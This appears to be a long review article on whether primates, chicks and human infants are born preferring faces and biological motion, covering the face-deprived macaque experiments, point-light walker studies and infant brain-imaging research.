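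Macaques normally develop "face patches", small regions that respond more to faces than to other objects. They lie along the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain, and emerge over the first five or six months of life. Arcaro's team scanned the monkeys with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood supply that accompany brain activity, while showing them faces, hands and objects in separate blocks. The controls had four or five face patches in the usual places. In the deprived monkeys, extra activity for faces was weak or absent, and its location varied between sessions.

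To measure this variability, the researchers correlated each monkey's activity maps across sessions. A correlation near 1 means that the same spots favoured the category each time. They also repeated the calculation without the spots that responded selectively to objects, because a stable response to objects can make a map of "faces minus objects" look stable too. The averages were then:

| Average correlation between sessions | Control monkeys | Face-deprived monkeys |
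|---|---|---|
| Faces compared with objects | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Hands compared with objects | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The deprived monkeys had stable hand regions but no stable face regions. Their hand regions averaged 311 cubic millimetres, against 202 in the controls. These regions probably hadn't taken over the space where face patches would have been, because the response to hands peaked deeper in the groove, roughly where controls have hand regions too, though Arcaro and colleagues did not rule out some competition for space. The deprived monkeys' regions for bodies and scenes were in the normal places, as was the map of the visual field across their cortex, so a general failure of development probably doesn't explain the lack of stable face regions.

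The same reversal appeared in what the monkeys looked at. The researchers showed them 266 pictures for three seconds each and tracked their gaze. All the monkeys were drawn to edges and small dark areas. On the 19 pictures with prominent faces and hands, all four controls looked more at the faces, while all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands.

Three monkeys is a very small group, although the difference was large and consistent within each animal. The controls not only saw faces but also had mothers and companions, which the deprived monkeys lacked. A better comparison would have been monkeys raised by the same staff who wore no masks. This difference in upbringing matters more for the hand preference than for the missing face patches, because a monkey that people feed and play with by hand might take an unusual interest in hands even if it could see people's faces.

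### Why the two experiments disagree

Arcaro and colleagues argue that Sugita's evidence is weaker than it seems. On their reading of his statistics, the deprived monkeys looked longer at faces than at objects on average, but the difference was significant only in the controls. They say the same of the test of whether the monkeys could tell faces apart. Sugita presents both results as positive findings, and later work, including that of Méary and colleagues and the review *Face processing in animal models*, has accepted them.

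The criticism from Arcaro's team weakens Sugita's case for an unlearned preference but gives little support to the opposite view. Even if the team is right about the numbers, a preference that falls short of significance in a small group isn't evidence of no preference, and a significant result in one group but not another doesn't show that the groups differ.

The tests also differed in what the monkeys could look at instead of faces. Sugita compared faces with objects, while Arcaro's team analysed pictures that contained both faces and hands. A monkey that mildly liked faces and strongly liked hands could prefer faces in the first test and seem indifferent to them in the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a face and a pair of hands each cover 10% of a picture, and that the monkey spends 40% of its looking time on the hands. If it spreads the other 60% evenly over the rest of the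 picture, the face gets about 6.7%. If it finds the face 1.5 times as attractive as the background, the face gets about 9.5%, still slightly less than its 10% share of the picture. A researcher who compared looking time with area would find no preference for faces in either case.

An innate preference may also have faded before Arcaro's team tested for it. Human newborns' tendency to track faces declines after about a month, and the team's monkeys first saw pictures of faces at three months. *Face processing in animal models* cites work on three-week-old rhesus macaques, also raised without faces, as support for an early, coarse representation of faces. That result also makes it less likely that a difference between Japanese and rhesus macaques explains the conflict. But fading can't explain why Sugita's monkeys still preferred faces after at least six months without them.

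Arcaro's team replies that a predisposition that needs experience of faces to survive is weak and hard to distinguish from learning. The two are hard to distinguish at three months, but much easier in the first days of life. If an animal that has seen no faces prefers them, it can't have learned that preference by looking.

The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that Morton and Johnson proposed as part of CONSPEC, could plausibly produce such a preference. *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* reports that it detects faces in under 50 milliseconds. If it does so at birth, it could turn a monkey towards faces before any face patches exist. However, the study tested only adults, and the response depended on signals passing through early visual cortex, which experience may have shaped.

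Both experiments are best explained if macaques that have never seen faces are at most weakly drawn to them. A weak attraction could show up when a face is paired with an uninteresting object but not when it is paired with a hand. It would also fit the modest preferences of human newborns. This explanation is still a guess, because nobody has tested the same face-deprived monkey on both pairings before it had seen real faces.

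### From importance to looking to brain regions

Face patches appear in almost the same places in every normal monkey, which needs explaining if monkeys aren't born with them. Regions for recent human inventions, such as written text and buildings, also appear in consistent places, and evolution can't have prepared a region for reading. To explain this consistency, Arcaro and colleagues propose that the cortex starts with a map of the visual field rather than a map of categories.

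Their earlier work had found this map in newborn macaques. Some parts of the cortex respond mainly to the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest, and others mainly to the periphery. The proposal then runs as follows:

1. Something in the infant's surroundings matters to it, because it brings food, comfort or play.
2. The infant learns to look straight at that thing.
3. The thing's image therefore keeps falling on the centre of gaze and activates the parts of the cortex that handle it.
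4. Repeated activity strengthens the connections in use, and competition between neighbouring cells gathers similar responses into clusters.

A normal monkey looks directly at faces, so several face patches form in cortex devoted to central vision. Scenes fill the whole view, so scene regions form where the map represents the periphery. Arcaro's scans matched this pattern. The order of development also fits, since the control monkeys looked at faces more than at hands long before they had stable face patches, which appear at about 150 to 200 days. The same laboratory had previously found that young monkeys trained intensively on symbols developed regions for them.

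This accounts well for where the patches form, but less well for why faces matter in the first place. The researchers suggest that carers' faces reliably accompany rewards, and that infants are also drawn to movement and to certain simple shapes. Both would be priors that aren't specific to faces. A crude preference for faces at birth could also start the process, and the rest would work the same way. The evidence shows only that looking at faces comes before the patches, not that it causes them. A stronger test would show two groups of monkeys the same faces but reward only one group for looking at them.

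### After the masks came off

The deprived monkeys later joined ordinary social groups and, according to Arcaro's team, fitted in normally. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review from the same research group, reports that these monkeys' face regions never became as strong as those of normally raised animals.

Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, tested three such monkeys who had since been seeing faces for two, three and five years, alongside three typically raised monkeys. The researchers showed them pairs of images of faces, hands and objects and recorded which ones they looked at. The monkeys with two and three years of exposure to faces still favoured hands, but the monkey with five years no longer did. The longer exposure may explain this, but with only one monkey at each stage, the cause could equally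 be a difference between individuals.

The researchers also recorded from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the area that contains the face patches. In all three deprived monkeys, the neurons had a mixed preference for faces and hands, whereas in controls they preferred faces alone. The researchers then showed pictures of 18 monkeys, each with a neutral and a threatening expression. From the controls' neural activity, they could identify each monkey across both expressions and each expression across different monkeys. In the deprived monkeys, neither identity nor expression had a significant effect on the neurons' responses.

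In another summary, Sharma and colleagues put more weight on recovery. They report that the monkeys came to look at faces habitually and developed some neural selectivity for them, which shows that this part of the brain can still change well after infancy. But the monkeys had lasting problems with identity, expression and viewpoint. Late experience seems to have made faces interesting to them but helped much less with telling faces apart.

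### People who gain sight late

It would be unethical to repeat the experiment with human infants. The nearest cases are children born blind with cataracts (clouding of the eye's lens) who gain sight through surgery years later. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* describes these children as having difficulty recognising faces and judging how facial features are arranged relative to one another.

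The children's problems with faces resemble the monkeys' lasting trouble with identity, but the children had missed seeing far more than faces. They also have difficulty judging global motion, the overall direction of many moving elements. Their problems with faces may therefore come from a general difficulty in combining information across a wide area.

The paper suggests that the cause may be a missed stage of visual training. Newborns have blurry vision, which may force them to learn large-scale structure before fine detail. Children who gain sight late may skip this useful stage because the eye and parts of the visual system continue to mature during blindness. They start with sharper vision than a newborn's and reach normal colour sensitivity within days. The face-deprived monkeys had an ordinary blurry infancy but saw no faces during it, so their results can't show whether the blur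 or just the age mattered.

### Infants who saw masked faces

The COVID-19 pandemic changed infants' experience of faces in a milder way. In *Infants' Visual Preference for Upright Faces During the COVID‐19 Pandemic in Japan* (2025), Shirai, Kawai and colleagues tested 64 infants between July 2021 and November 2022, when more than 90% of people in Japan wore masks. Half were four to five months old and half seven to eight months old. The researchers posted tablets to the infants' homes, where a parent held the infant in front of the screen. Each infant saw a computer-generated face beside the same face upside down, twice with a surgical mask and twice without.

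| Share of looking time on the upright face | Masked | Unmasked |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 months | 65% | 57% |
| 7–8 months | 56% | 55% |

Three of these four averages were significantly above 50%. The younger infants' preference for unmasked faces just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Across both ages, the preference was stronger for masked faces (p = 0.022), which Shirai and colleagues suggest may reflect how often the infants had seen masks.

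The averages make that explanation doubtful, because almost all of the difference comes from the younger group. The researchers had expected most of it to come from the older infants, who went out more and so should have had more practice with masked faces, since people rarely wore masks at home. Parents' estimates of how many people their infant had seen in masks didn't reliably predict the infant's preference either, but nearly all parents chose one of the top two of the five options, which left little variation to analyse.

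A mask also makes a face more top-heavy, because it covers the mouth and leaves the eyes visible. That might have strengthened the preference even in infants with no experience of masks, although a general top-heavy bias seems to give way to a more specific preference for faces over the first few months. The study did not include infants tested before the pandemic, who would have helped to separate these explanations. In a similar test published in 2023, using photographs of white women, Galusca and colleagues found no overall preference for upright masked faces, and their 9- to 12-month-olds preferred the inverted ones.

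The Japanese result shows that infants can respond to a face with its lower half hidden, but not what happens when infants grow up without faces. These infants saw their families' whole faces every day, and they saw strangers' eyes above the masks. Arcaro's monkeys had no unmasked family to look at, and a welder's mask hides the eyes as well.

### Hands in place of faces

The carers were probably the most important things in the deprived monkeys' world, and the monkeys gave priority to one part of them. This supports the idea that a learner without a face detector will still pick out people if they matter to it. But the monkeys preferred a different part from the one that normal monkeys and human infants favour, and two of them still preferred that part years later. The part of a person that gets priority therefore seems to depend heavily on what the learner sees and what rewards it.

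A preference for hands is also much less than a concept of people. The monkeys' hand regions responded almost identically to monkey hands and gloved human hands, so this activity would not have let them tell which species they were looking at. The monkeys could also see their own hands. They may have connected their carers' hands, bodies and voices into a single idea of a person, but neither the scans nor the gaze tests could show this.

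The hands that held the bottle were also among the things that moved most in the room, so the experiment can't separate the effect of food from the effect of movement. The masks hid faces, but the monkeys still saw plenty of living movement, which might have drawn their attention whether or not it brought food.

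## Chicks and newborns watching living movement

Movement is hard to study on its own, because an animal that walks past also has a shape, a texture and usually a face. In the 1970s the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson isolated it by fixing small lights to actors' joints and filming them so that only about a dozen moving dots were visible. Adults watching these point-light displays recognise a walking person in about a fifth of a second. A single frame looks like scattered dots, so viewers must be recognising the body from its movement.

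The displays also let an experimenter change one aspect of the movement and keep another. In a "scrambled" walker, for example, each dot moves exactly as it did before but starts from a different place, so the overall figure disappears.

### Chicks hatched in the dark

Chicks suit this research because they can walk towards whatever attracts them within hours of hatching, and researchers can keep them in darkness until then. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, incubated and hatched 765 chicks in darkness. Two hours after hatching, each chick spent half an hour on a slow treadmill in a dark room, because earlier work had found that unlearned preferences need some physical activity to develop. The researchers then put it in an 80 cm runway with a screen behind glass at each end, and timed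 how long it stayed near each screen over six minutes. Each chick was tested once, so the displays on the screens were the first things it had seen.

Every display had 13 bright dots with the same average speed. To make the walking hen, the researchers marked the joints of a real hen on video, frame by frame, and removed its forward movement so that it walked on the spot. There were four other displays:

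- a walking cat, made in the same way
- a scrambled hen, with each dot shifted by 1 cm
- a rigid hen, made by rotating one frozen frame about a vertical axis
- random dots, which moved in arbitrary directions

The chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near the rigid hen or the random dots. They also preferred the walking cat to both of these, and showed no preference between the cat and the hen, even though cats can prey on chicks. The scrambled hen attracted them as much as the intact one. These null results are more informative than most in this field because each comparison used 95 chicks, enough for a little over an 80% chance of detecting even a fairly small preference (*d* = 0.3).

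The chicks were more likely responding to how individual dots moved than to the skeleton's "semi-rigid" movement, in which the two ends of a bone stay a fixed distance apart while the bone swings. Vallortigara and colleagues favor the semi-rigid explanation, but it doesn't quite fit the scrambled hen, which the chicks liked even though scrambling breaks those fixed distances. Suppose a knee and a foot are 1 cm apart, and scrambling moves the knee dot 1 cm to the left and the foot dot 1 cm to the right. When the lower leg swings 30 degrees to the right, the real joints stay 1 cm apart, but the distance between the scrambled dots grows from 2.2 to 2.6 cm. A crude sense of layout may also have helped, since the display was about 5 cm across and a 1 cm shift would leave many of the foot dots near the bottom.

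Experiments with adults suggest that the feet are an especially important cue. Adults can tell which way a scrambled walker is facing if the dots from its legs are intact and the right way up. In *The processing of social stimuli in early infancy*, Simion, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2011) describe a theory that vertebrates have an inborn "life detector" tuned to the way feet swing and fall under gravity. The theory's proponents compare this detector to CONSPEC. A learned system, comparable to CONLERN, would later recognise whole bodies and their actions.

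A chick could do well with a detector this crude. Newly hatched chicks imprint, forming a lasting attachment to something they see early in life. The first walking animal a chick sees is much more likely to be its mother than a cat, so a preference for anything that walks will usually lead the chick to imprint on her.

### Two-day-old babies

Simion, Regolin and Bulf (2008), in *A predisposition for biological motion in the newborn baby*, showed two-day-old babies the displays used with the chicks. They first tested whether the babies could tell the walking hen from random dots. Babies who had got used to one display became more interested when the other appeared, so they could tell the two apart.

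The second experiment showed both displays side by side. *Babies in society*, a set of seminar slides (Simion, 2012), reports that 12 babies took part and spent 60% of their looking time on the hen. The slides' test statistic (*t* = 3.75) implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 66%. National Geographic's *Newborn babies have a preference for the way living things move* gives a higher figure, about two-thirds, and mentions 18 babies. In the third experiment, 13 babies saw the hen beside an upside-down copy of itself and looked longer at the upright one (*t* = 2.43, *p* < 0.05).

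Random dots are a weak comparison, because they don't form a coherent figure at all. Bardi, Regolin and Simion (2011), in *Biological motion preference in humans at birth*, therefore used the rigid hen, and newborns still preferred the walking one. After habituation, another group could tell the walking hen from the scrambled hen, but a third group had no preference between them. On every comparison that both species faced, the babies' choices matched the chicks':

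| Pair of displays | Chicks' preference | Newborns' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Walking hen, random dots | Walking hen | Walking hen |
| Walking hen, rigid hen | Walking hen | Walking hen |
| Walking hen, scrambled hen | None | None |
| Walking hen, walking cat | None | Not tested |
| Upright hen, inverted hen | Not tested | Upright hen |

Simion and colleagues argued in a 2011 chapter that using a hen ruled out any earlier experience with this kind of movement. The babies had never seen a hen, but they had been watching people for two days. If they were responding to something that all walking vertebrates share, they could have learned it from people. The chicks are better evidence against learning because they had seen nothing before the test.

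The babies may also have been responding to some simpler property of the dots rather than to life. When a rigid figure turns about a vertical axis, its dots move only from side to side in straight lines, whereas the walking hen's dots swing or trace ellipses. The random dots moved in all directions but had no regular rhythm, at least in the chicks' version. A baby who liked rhythmic movement along curved paths would therefore have chosen the walking hen both times. Adding a display of a pendulum or a swaying branch would have helped test this explanation.

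The preference is also fragile. In *Preference for point-light human biological motion in newborns* (2014), Bidet-Ildei and colleagues found that three-day-olds preferred a human figure walking on the spot to random dots. The preference disappeared when both displays travelled across the screen, as a real walker would. Travelling movement may attract newborns so strongly that it hides their other preferences.

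Roberti, Addabbo and colleagues (2024), in *Newborns' perception of approach and withdrawal from biological movement*, made the walker approach or move away instead, and showed 24 newborns one display at a time. On average, the babies looked at an approaching person for 14.5 seconds, a departing person for 10.0 and departing scrambled dots for 14.5. Overall, they looked no longer at human figures than at scrambled ones. Roberti and colleagues interpret this as an early predisposition towards social closeness. The short looking time for a departing person stands out because a general attraction to biological motion doesn't predict it.

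### When unnatural movement gets the longer look

A year before the hen experiments with babies, Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007), in *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*, had found what looks like the opposite result. They used a single dot moving around a circle or an ellipse. When people draw a curve, their hand slows down on the tight bends according to a rule known as the two-thirds power law. For the speed along the path, the rule is

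speed = *k* × *r*^(1/3),

where *r* is the radius of the curve at that point and *k* is a constant. (The "two-thirds" comes from writing the same rule in terms of angular speed.) The ellipse was about 3.3 times as long as it was wide, which makes the radius on its flat sides 37 times the radius at its ends. The cube root of 37 is about 3.3, so a naturally moving dot travels 3.3 times as fast along the sides as around the ends. Adults see this as a constant speed, and see a dot that really does keep a constant speed as uneven. On a circle the radius never changes, so there the natural movement is steady.

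To make the unnatural displays, Méary's team swapped the speeds. The dot on the ellipse kept a steady speed, and the dot on the circle sped up and slowed down. A simple liking for steady or uneven movement therefore couldn't produce the same preference on both shapes. Of 84 newborns tested, 51 gave usable data. They looked at the unnatural movement for an average of 26.1 seconds and at the natural movement for 20.5 (*p* = 0.03). The difference was small, accounting for 4% of the variation in looking time, and was reliable only in the first half of the test.

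Méary and colleagues suggest that the babies may have looked longer at the unnatural dot because its movement violated their expectations, or because it was harder to follow. Simion's group interprets longer looking as attraction. Both teams conclude that newborns are sensitive to biological motion, although Simion's group found that they look at it more and Méary's found that they look at it less. If either result supports the conclusion, only finding no difference could count against it.

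The two results can both be right, since a dot going round an ellipse moves like a drawing hand, not a walking leg. The timing also suggests that different processes were involved. Méary's babies looked equally at the two dots for the first few seconds, then began to look more at the unnatural one. A reflex that turns the eyes towards living things should work at once, while surprise or difficulty would take longer to build up. The experiment can't separate surprise from difficulty, so it shows that newborns distinguish the movements but not that they expected the natural one.

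### The gap at two months

In the first study of infants watching point-light displays, in 1982, Fox and McDaniel concluded that infants need some visual experience before they prefer biological motion. According to *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline*, two-month-olds had no preference between a walker and other moving dots, while four- and six-month-olds preferred an upright walker to an inverted one. Only the six-month-olds preferred a moving hand with dots on its joints to one with the dots placed elsewhere.

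The earlier work tested only ten two-month-olds, in trials of about 15 seconds, so it could easily have missed a preference. But a later test of 33 infants of that age, with trials of about a minute, also found no preference. These infants spent 46.5% of their looking time on an upright human figure shown beside an inverted one, which is not reliably different from half. The share was 56% at three months and 64% by two years.

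Together with the newborn results, this looks like the dip in newborns' face tracking, and it may have the same explanation, that an early reflex fades before a learned system takes over. Without the newborn results, it would look like a preference that infants acquire in their third month. The rise from three months to two years fits learning well. The evidence for the earlier dip is weaker, because the newborns and the two-month-olds were different babies watching different displays, and the older infants also heard a soundtrack. Testing the same babies from birth with the same displays would settle whether the dip is real.

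### Starting and speeding up

A single moving shape can look alive to an adult if it starts moving or changes speed without anything touching it. In an experiment published in 2017, Di Giorgio's team showed newborns an object that visibly started from rest and another that was already moving when it appeared. The babies preferred the one that started by itself.

In *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*, Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2021) then showed each newborn an object that changed speed beside one that didn't. The babies were 43 hours old on average.

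| What the changing object did | Number of babies | Share of looking time it received |
|---|---|---|
| Sped up | 12 | 47.8% |
| Slowed down | 11 | 49.4% |
| Sped up, then slowed down | 13 | 55.1% |
| Slowed down, then sped up | 12 | 49.3% |

Only the third preference was reliable (*p* = 0.033). This is weak evidence on its own, because even if newborns had no preferences, four independent tests would have a 19% chance of producing at least one result below the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is more believable because chicks with no visual experience also preferred a ball that sped up and then slowed down, and they lost the preference when the researchers hid the moments when its speed changed. Adults are also especially likely to see an object as alive when it speeds up and then slows down.

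Suddenness alone doesn't explain the 2017 result, because the newborns ignored a single sudden jump in speed. Still, the speed changes in these experiments were abrupt, while a real animal speeds up gradually. Chicks prefer gradual, natural changes of speed. Newborns showed no such preference when tested with point-light displays of grasping hands, but those displays were much more complicated than a single ball.

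### Does the newborn preference depend on experience?

Lunghi and Di Giorgio review this research in *I like the way you move* (2024) and argue that babies are born with a coarse attentional filter for living movement. They suggest that humans share this filter with other vertebrates and that it probably works through structures beneath the cortex. In their account, experience then builds on the filter as infants learn to recognise bodies and eventually to understand what people intend.

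Lunghi and Di Giorgio are less certain about the filter's origin than this suggests. They call the role of experience "the missing piece of the puzzle" and describe accounts of the newborn brain mechanisms as almost speculative, but elsewhere in the review they call the biases "experience-independent". The human evidence doesn't establish that, because nearly all of it comes from babies at least a day old. Lunghi and Di Giorgio suggest studying fetuses, which would help, although projecting a walking figure through the wall of the womb would be harder than projecting three dots.

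The case for an unlearned bias therefore rests mainly on the chicks, though experience plays a part in chicks too. In *Visual exposure to point-light animation induces a predisposed preference to biological motion*, Miura and Matsushima found that the preference for biological motion was weak in untrained chicks and stronger in chicks that had already watched moving dots, even if the dots didn't show an animal. Watching a rigidly moving toy also strengthens the preference, apparently because imprinting sends thyroid hormone into the chick's forebrain.

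A chick can't learn how animals walk by watching a rigid toy, so the experience seems to trigger or strengthen the preference without supplying its content. That makes the preference innate in the sense used here, even though it depends on the chick having seen something. The chicks had walked on a treadmill before the test, so they might have learned the pattern from feeling their own legs move. This seems unlikely, because they would have had to recognize that feeling in moving dots the first time they saw any, and newborn babies, who have never walked, seem to have a similar preference.

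The matching choices make it plausible that humans and chicks inherited the same mechanism, but they don't prove it, because two species can develop the same preferences through different mechanisms.

### What the preference picks out

In his doctoral thesis, Lunghi arranges living movement in three nested levels. The broadest is animate motion, which covers anything that starts by itself or changes speed, including wind-up toys and driverless cars. The next is the motion of legged vertebrates, whose skeletons constrain how they move, and the narrowest is human motion. The experiments with single objects concern the broadest level, and the walking hen belongs to the middle level. None of the newborn experiments described here paired a walking person with another walking animal, so they provide no evidence of a preference for human motion specifically.

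The chicks are more informative about species, because they had a choice between a hen and a cat and treated them alike. Their preference for the shape of an animal's head is just as broad. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* describes experiments in which chicks with no relevant experience approached the stuffed head of a hen, a duck or a polecat.

Chicks can respond to more about a point-light figure than how its dots move. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, gave chicks with no visual experience a choice between two point-light hens facing each other and two hens back to back. Females preferred the hens that faced each other. Males had no preference, which the researchers had expected because male chicks are less sociable. The females must have used the direction each hen faced, or something closely related to it. This preference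 is more social than a liking for swinging feet, but it does not show a preference for a particular species, because every figure was a hen.

A general preference for things that walk is enough to direct a human baby's attention to people in a maternity ward, where almost everything that walks is a person. At home, the same preference would also direct the baby's attention to the family dog.

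## Brain scans of infants sorting the living from the non-living

Looking times can miss distinctions that infants already make. Looking-time studies had found no sign that infants distinguish animals from inanimate things before about ten months. But O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* that brain scans already show different activity in the visual cortex for the two categories at two months.

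The team, based in Dublin, used functional MRI (fMRI) to scan 130 awake infants at about two months and half of them again at nine months. After discarding scans with too much head movement, the researchers had usable data from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds, which they compared with scans of 17 adults. During the scans, the infants heard nursery rhymes and saw pictures one at a time, each doubling in size over three seconds to hold their attention.

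The pictures came from 12 categories, with three pictures in each. Four categories were animals: cats, birds, squirrels and crabs. The others were rubber ducks, food, dishware, towels, fences, trees, shopping carts and supermarket shelves. The researchers counted trees as inanimate even though they are alive, so the "animacy" contrast is between animals and everything else.

People were not one of the study's categories. The team left out human faces because humans probably have specialised mechanisms for them and because earlier scans had already found responses to faces in infants. The study therefore can't show directly whether two-month-olds have a category for people.

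### Comparing patterns of activity

An fMRI scanner measures activity in small cubes of brain tissue, or voxels. A picture of a cat produces more activity in some voxels than in others, and representational similarity analysis compares the patterns that different pictures produce. Suppose a researcher shows an infant four pictures and correlates the patterns for each pair. The higher the correlation, the more alike the two patterns are. With invented numbers, the results might be:

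| | Bird | Towel | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Bird | | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Towel | | | 0.5 |

If the brain sorts things by animacy, brain responses to the cat and bird should be similar, and so should responses to the towel and fence. These are the two most similar of the six pairs. The researcher ranks the pairs by similarity and correlates the ranking with the prediction. The result is 0.83. This is the highest possible score here, rather than 1, because the prediction doesn't specify an order within the two matching pairs or within the four mixed pairs. If the cat and bird had correlated at only 0.15, the bird and towel would have ranked above them and the score would have fallen to 0.62.

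O'Doherty's team did this with 36 pictures, which make 630 pairs. They compared each infant's patterns with those of other infants and averaged the results, so only structure the infants shared could remain.

Animals might also produce similar patterns just because they have similar shapes or colours. The researchers measured the size, elongation, colour and compactness of each picture and calculated a partial correlation, which removes whatever part of the match these four features can explain. They focused on the ventral visual cortex, which runs along the underside of the brain and helps adults recognise what they see. The remaining correlations there were:

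| Distinction | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and inanimate things | 0.198 | 0.552 | 0.657 |
| Large and small inanimate things | 0.089 | 0.299 | 0.263 |

The animacy result at two months is modest but looks real. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.164 to 0.233, which is probably too narrow because the team resampled 14,108 pairs of scans as if they were independent, although each scan appeared in more than 160 pairs. More reassuringly, when the researchers split the two-month-olds into halves, the two halves' average similarity tables correlated at 0.74 after a standard adjustment for the smaller samples.

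The rise by nine months is large, and head movement doesn't seem to explain it, since the main findings held in a smaller sample with age groups matched for movement. The adult figure is harder to compare with the others because the researchers chose the pictures partly because they produced strong, distinct responses in these same adults. This probably makes the adults' categories look sharper than they would with other pictures.

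The result also describes infants as a group. Among 38 infants with enough data at both ages, an infant's patterns at two months were no more similar to their own patterns at nine months than to another infant's.

### The rubber duck

In all three age groups, the patterns for the rubber duck grouped with those for the animals. The adults knew that a rubber duck isn't alive, so this part of the brain seems to sort things by whether they look like animals. The infants may not have known that animals are alive or move by themselves. As O'Doherty says in The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, the study shows that infants can distinguish a cat but leaves open whether they know what a cat is.

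It isn't clear which part of an animal's appearance mattered. The team controlled for four features, but not for eyes, fur or curved outlines. Cats, birds, squirrels and rubber ducks all have faces, so leaving out human faces didn't remove all faces. Some of the animacy result could come from a response to eyes and heads. Pictures of animals with their heads hidden would help test this.

The result is also an example of representing a category without privileging it. The two-month-olds' brains responded differently to animals, but there is no evidence that this difference affected what they chose to look at.

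### Comparing infants with neural networks

The team also gave the 36 pictures to AlexNet, an image-recognition network with eight layers. They used three versions:

- an untrained network, whose connections had random strengths
- a network that had learned to name the objects in labelled photographs
- a network trained by self-supervised learning, which uses no labels and here meant, roughly, learning to respond alike to altered copies of one photograph and differently to other photographs

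For each layer of the network, the researchers made a table of how similarly it responded to each pair of pictures and compared it with the table from the infants' brains. Training improved the match at both ages, whether or not it used labels. The infants' ventral cortex was most like the deeper layers, which respond to complex features that help tell objects apart. The result without labels is more relevant to two-month-olds, who don't know the names of anything.

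This shows that a general learning system can acquire features like those in an infant's visual cortex from pictures alone, without a built-in animal detector. It supports the claim that the category is learnable, but not that it is easy to learn, because the networks learned from a huge collection of internet photographs. A two-month-old has seen far less variety, and with blurry vision.

The comparison also leaves open whether the infants learned these features, because evolution adapts brains to the visual world too. O'Doherty and colleagues give the example of cells in the retina that compare the light at the centre of a small patch with the light around it, which is an efficient way to detect edges. An animal can inherit this wiring, even though a network can learn to detect edges from photographs. If evolution had similarly prepared the ventral cortex to recognise kinds of things, its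 activity might resemble a trained network's before the infant had seen anything.

O'Doherty and colleagues favour the view that infants start with some innate responsiveness to categories and quickly adapt it to their surroundings. They doubt that experience alone explains the result, because two-month-olds still have poor colour vision and see little detail. Their doubt is reasonable, but it isn't a strong argument, because newborns learn to prefer their mother's face within hours. Two months is plenty of time to learn about broad visual categories.

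The premature infants in the study could provide better evidence. Of the 130 infants scanned at two months, 29 were premature, and the team counted every infant's age from the due date. An infant born six weeks early had therefore been able to see for about six weeks longer than a full-term infant of the same corrected age. The premature infants should be ahead if visual experience produces the categories, but not if the timing depends on brain maturation. Premature infants often have medical problems that would complicate this comparison, but it would still be informative. The team plans to make it and so far reports only that the results hold when the premature infants are excluded.

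### When responses to faces appear

Faces bear much more directly on whether infants recognise people. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (Yan, Tung and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence for a face category that appears later than the animal category in the Dublin study. The researchers recorded EEG from 45 infants aged 3 to 15 months, some at more than one age, while showing them a rapid stream of grey pictures of faces, limbs, corridors, written characters and cars.

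The experiment used a version of the frequency tagging Buiatti's team had used with newborns. Pictures appeared at a rate of 4.286 a second. In one condition, every fifth picture was a face, and the four in between came from the other categories in random order. Brain activity at a fifth of the picture rate, or 0.857 times a second, would therefore show a response specific to faces. Other conditions tested each of the remaining categories in the same way.

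The 17 infants aged 3 to 4 months responded to the pictures in general but showed no reliable response specific to faces. Reliable responses to faces appeared at 4 to 6 months, and those to limbs, corridors and written characters appeared only at 6 to 8 months.

Yan's team also used a computer to predict which category an infant was seeing by comparing the infant's brain activity with that of others in the same age group. The predictions were correct for faces in 64% of infants aged 4 to 6 months and 93% of those aged 6 to 8 months, compared with 20% expected by chance. For each of the other categories, they were correct in fewer than 40% of infants.

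Yan and colleagues conclude that infants learn these categories, including faces, and suggest that faces come first because young infants see so many of them. They acknowledge that brain maturation could also explain the order. Evolution can't easily explain the whole sequence, because responses to limbs and written characters appeared in the same age group, yet humans evolved with limbs and not with writing. The early response to faces is consistent with either learning or evolution.

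### Why scans find faces earlier

Several years before the Dublin study, Deen, Richardson and colleagues scanned 17 awake infants for *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* (2017) and got usable data from nine. Some areas responded more to faces than to scenes, and they were in much the same places as in adults. But in the six infants who had also seen objects, no area responded more to faces than to objects, so the study did not find face-selective areas.

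This turned out to be largely a problem with the equipment. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway*, scanned infants aged two to nine months at higher resolution, using a new head coil (the part of the scanner that picks up the signal). At the location of the adult fusiform face area, a face-selective region on the underside of the brain, they found stronger responses to faces than to bodies, objects or scenes. They did not find this selectivity when they analysed scans of other infants from the older coil in the same way.

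Arcaro's team proposed that face regions grow out of a simpler map of the visual field. Some versions of this idea hold that the future face area first responds to curved shapes and coarse detail. In Kosakowski's 2022 experiment, the object videos and an abstract swirling pattern contained more curves and coarse detail than the face videos, but the area still responded most to faces, so a preference for those features doesn't explain the infants' responses. However, the infants had had at least two months to learn about faces, so experience may still have been necessary.

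In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) combined scans from both coils to look for changes with age. In the younger half of the sample, aged about two to five months, they found face-selective responses near the fusiform face area. They also found these responses in the superior temporal sulcus and the medial prefrontal cortex, which have broader social roles in adults. The younger infants didn't yet show face-selective responses near the occipital face area, which lies further back.

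These results conflict with Yan's less than they seem to. The younger half included infants up to about five months old, overlapping in age with Yan's 4- to 6-month-olds, so its average doesn't establish that three-month-olds' brains are face-selective. The results conflict mainly over the few months before this overlap, for which both teams had small samples.

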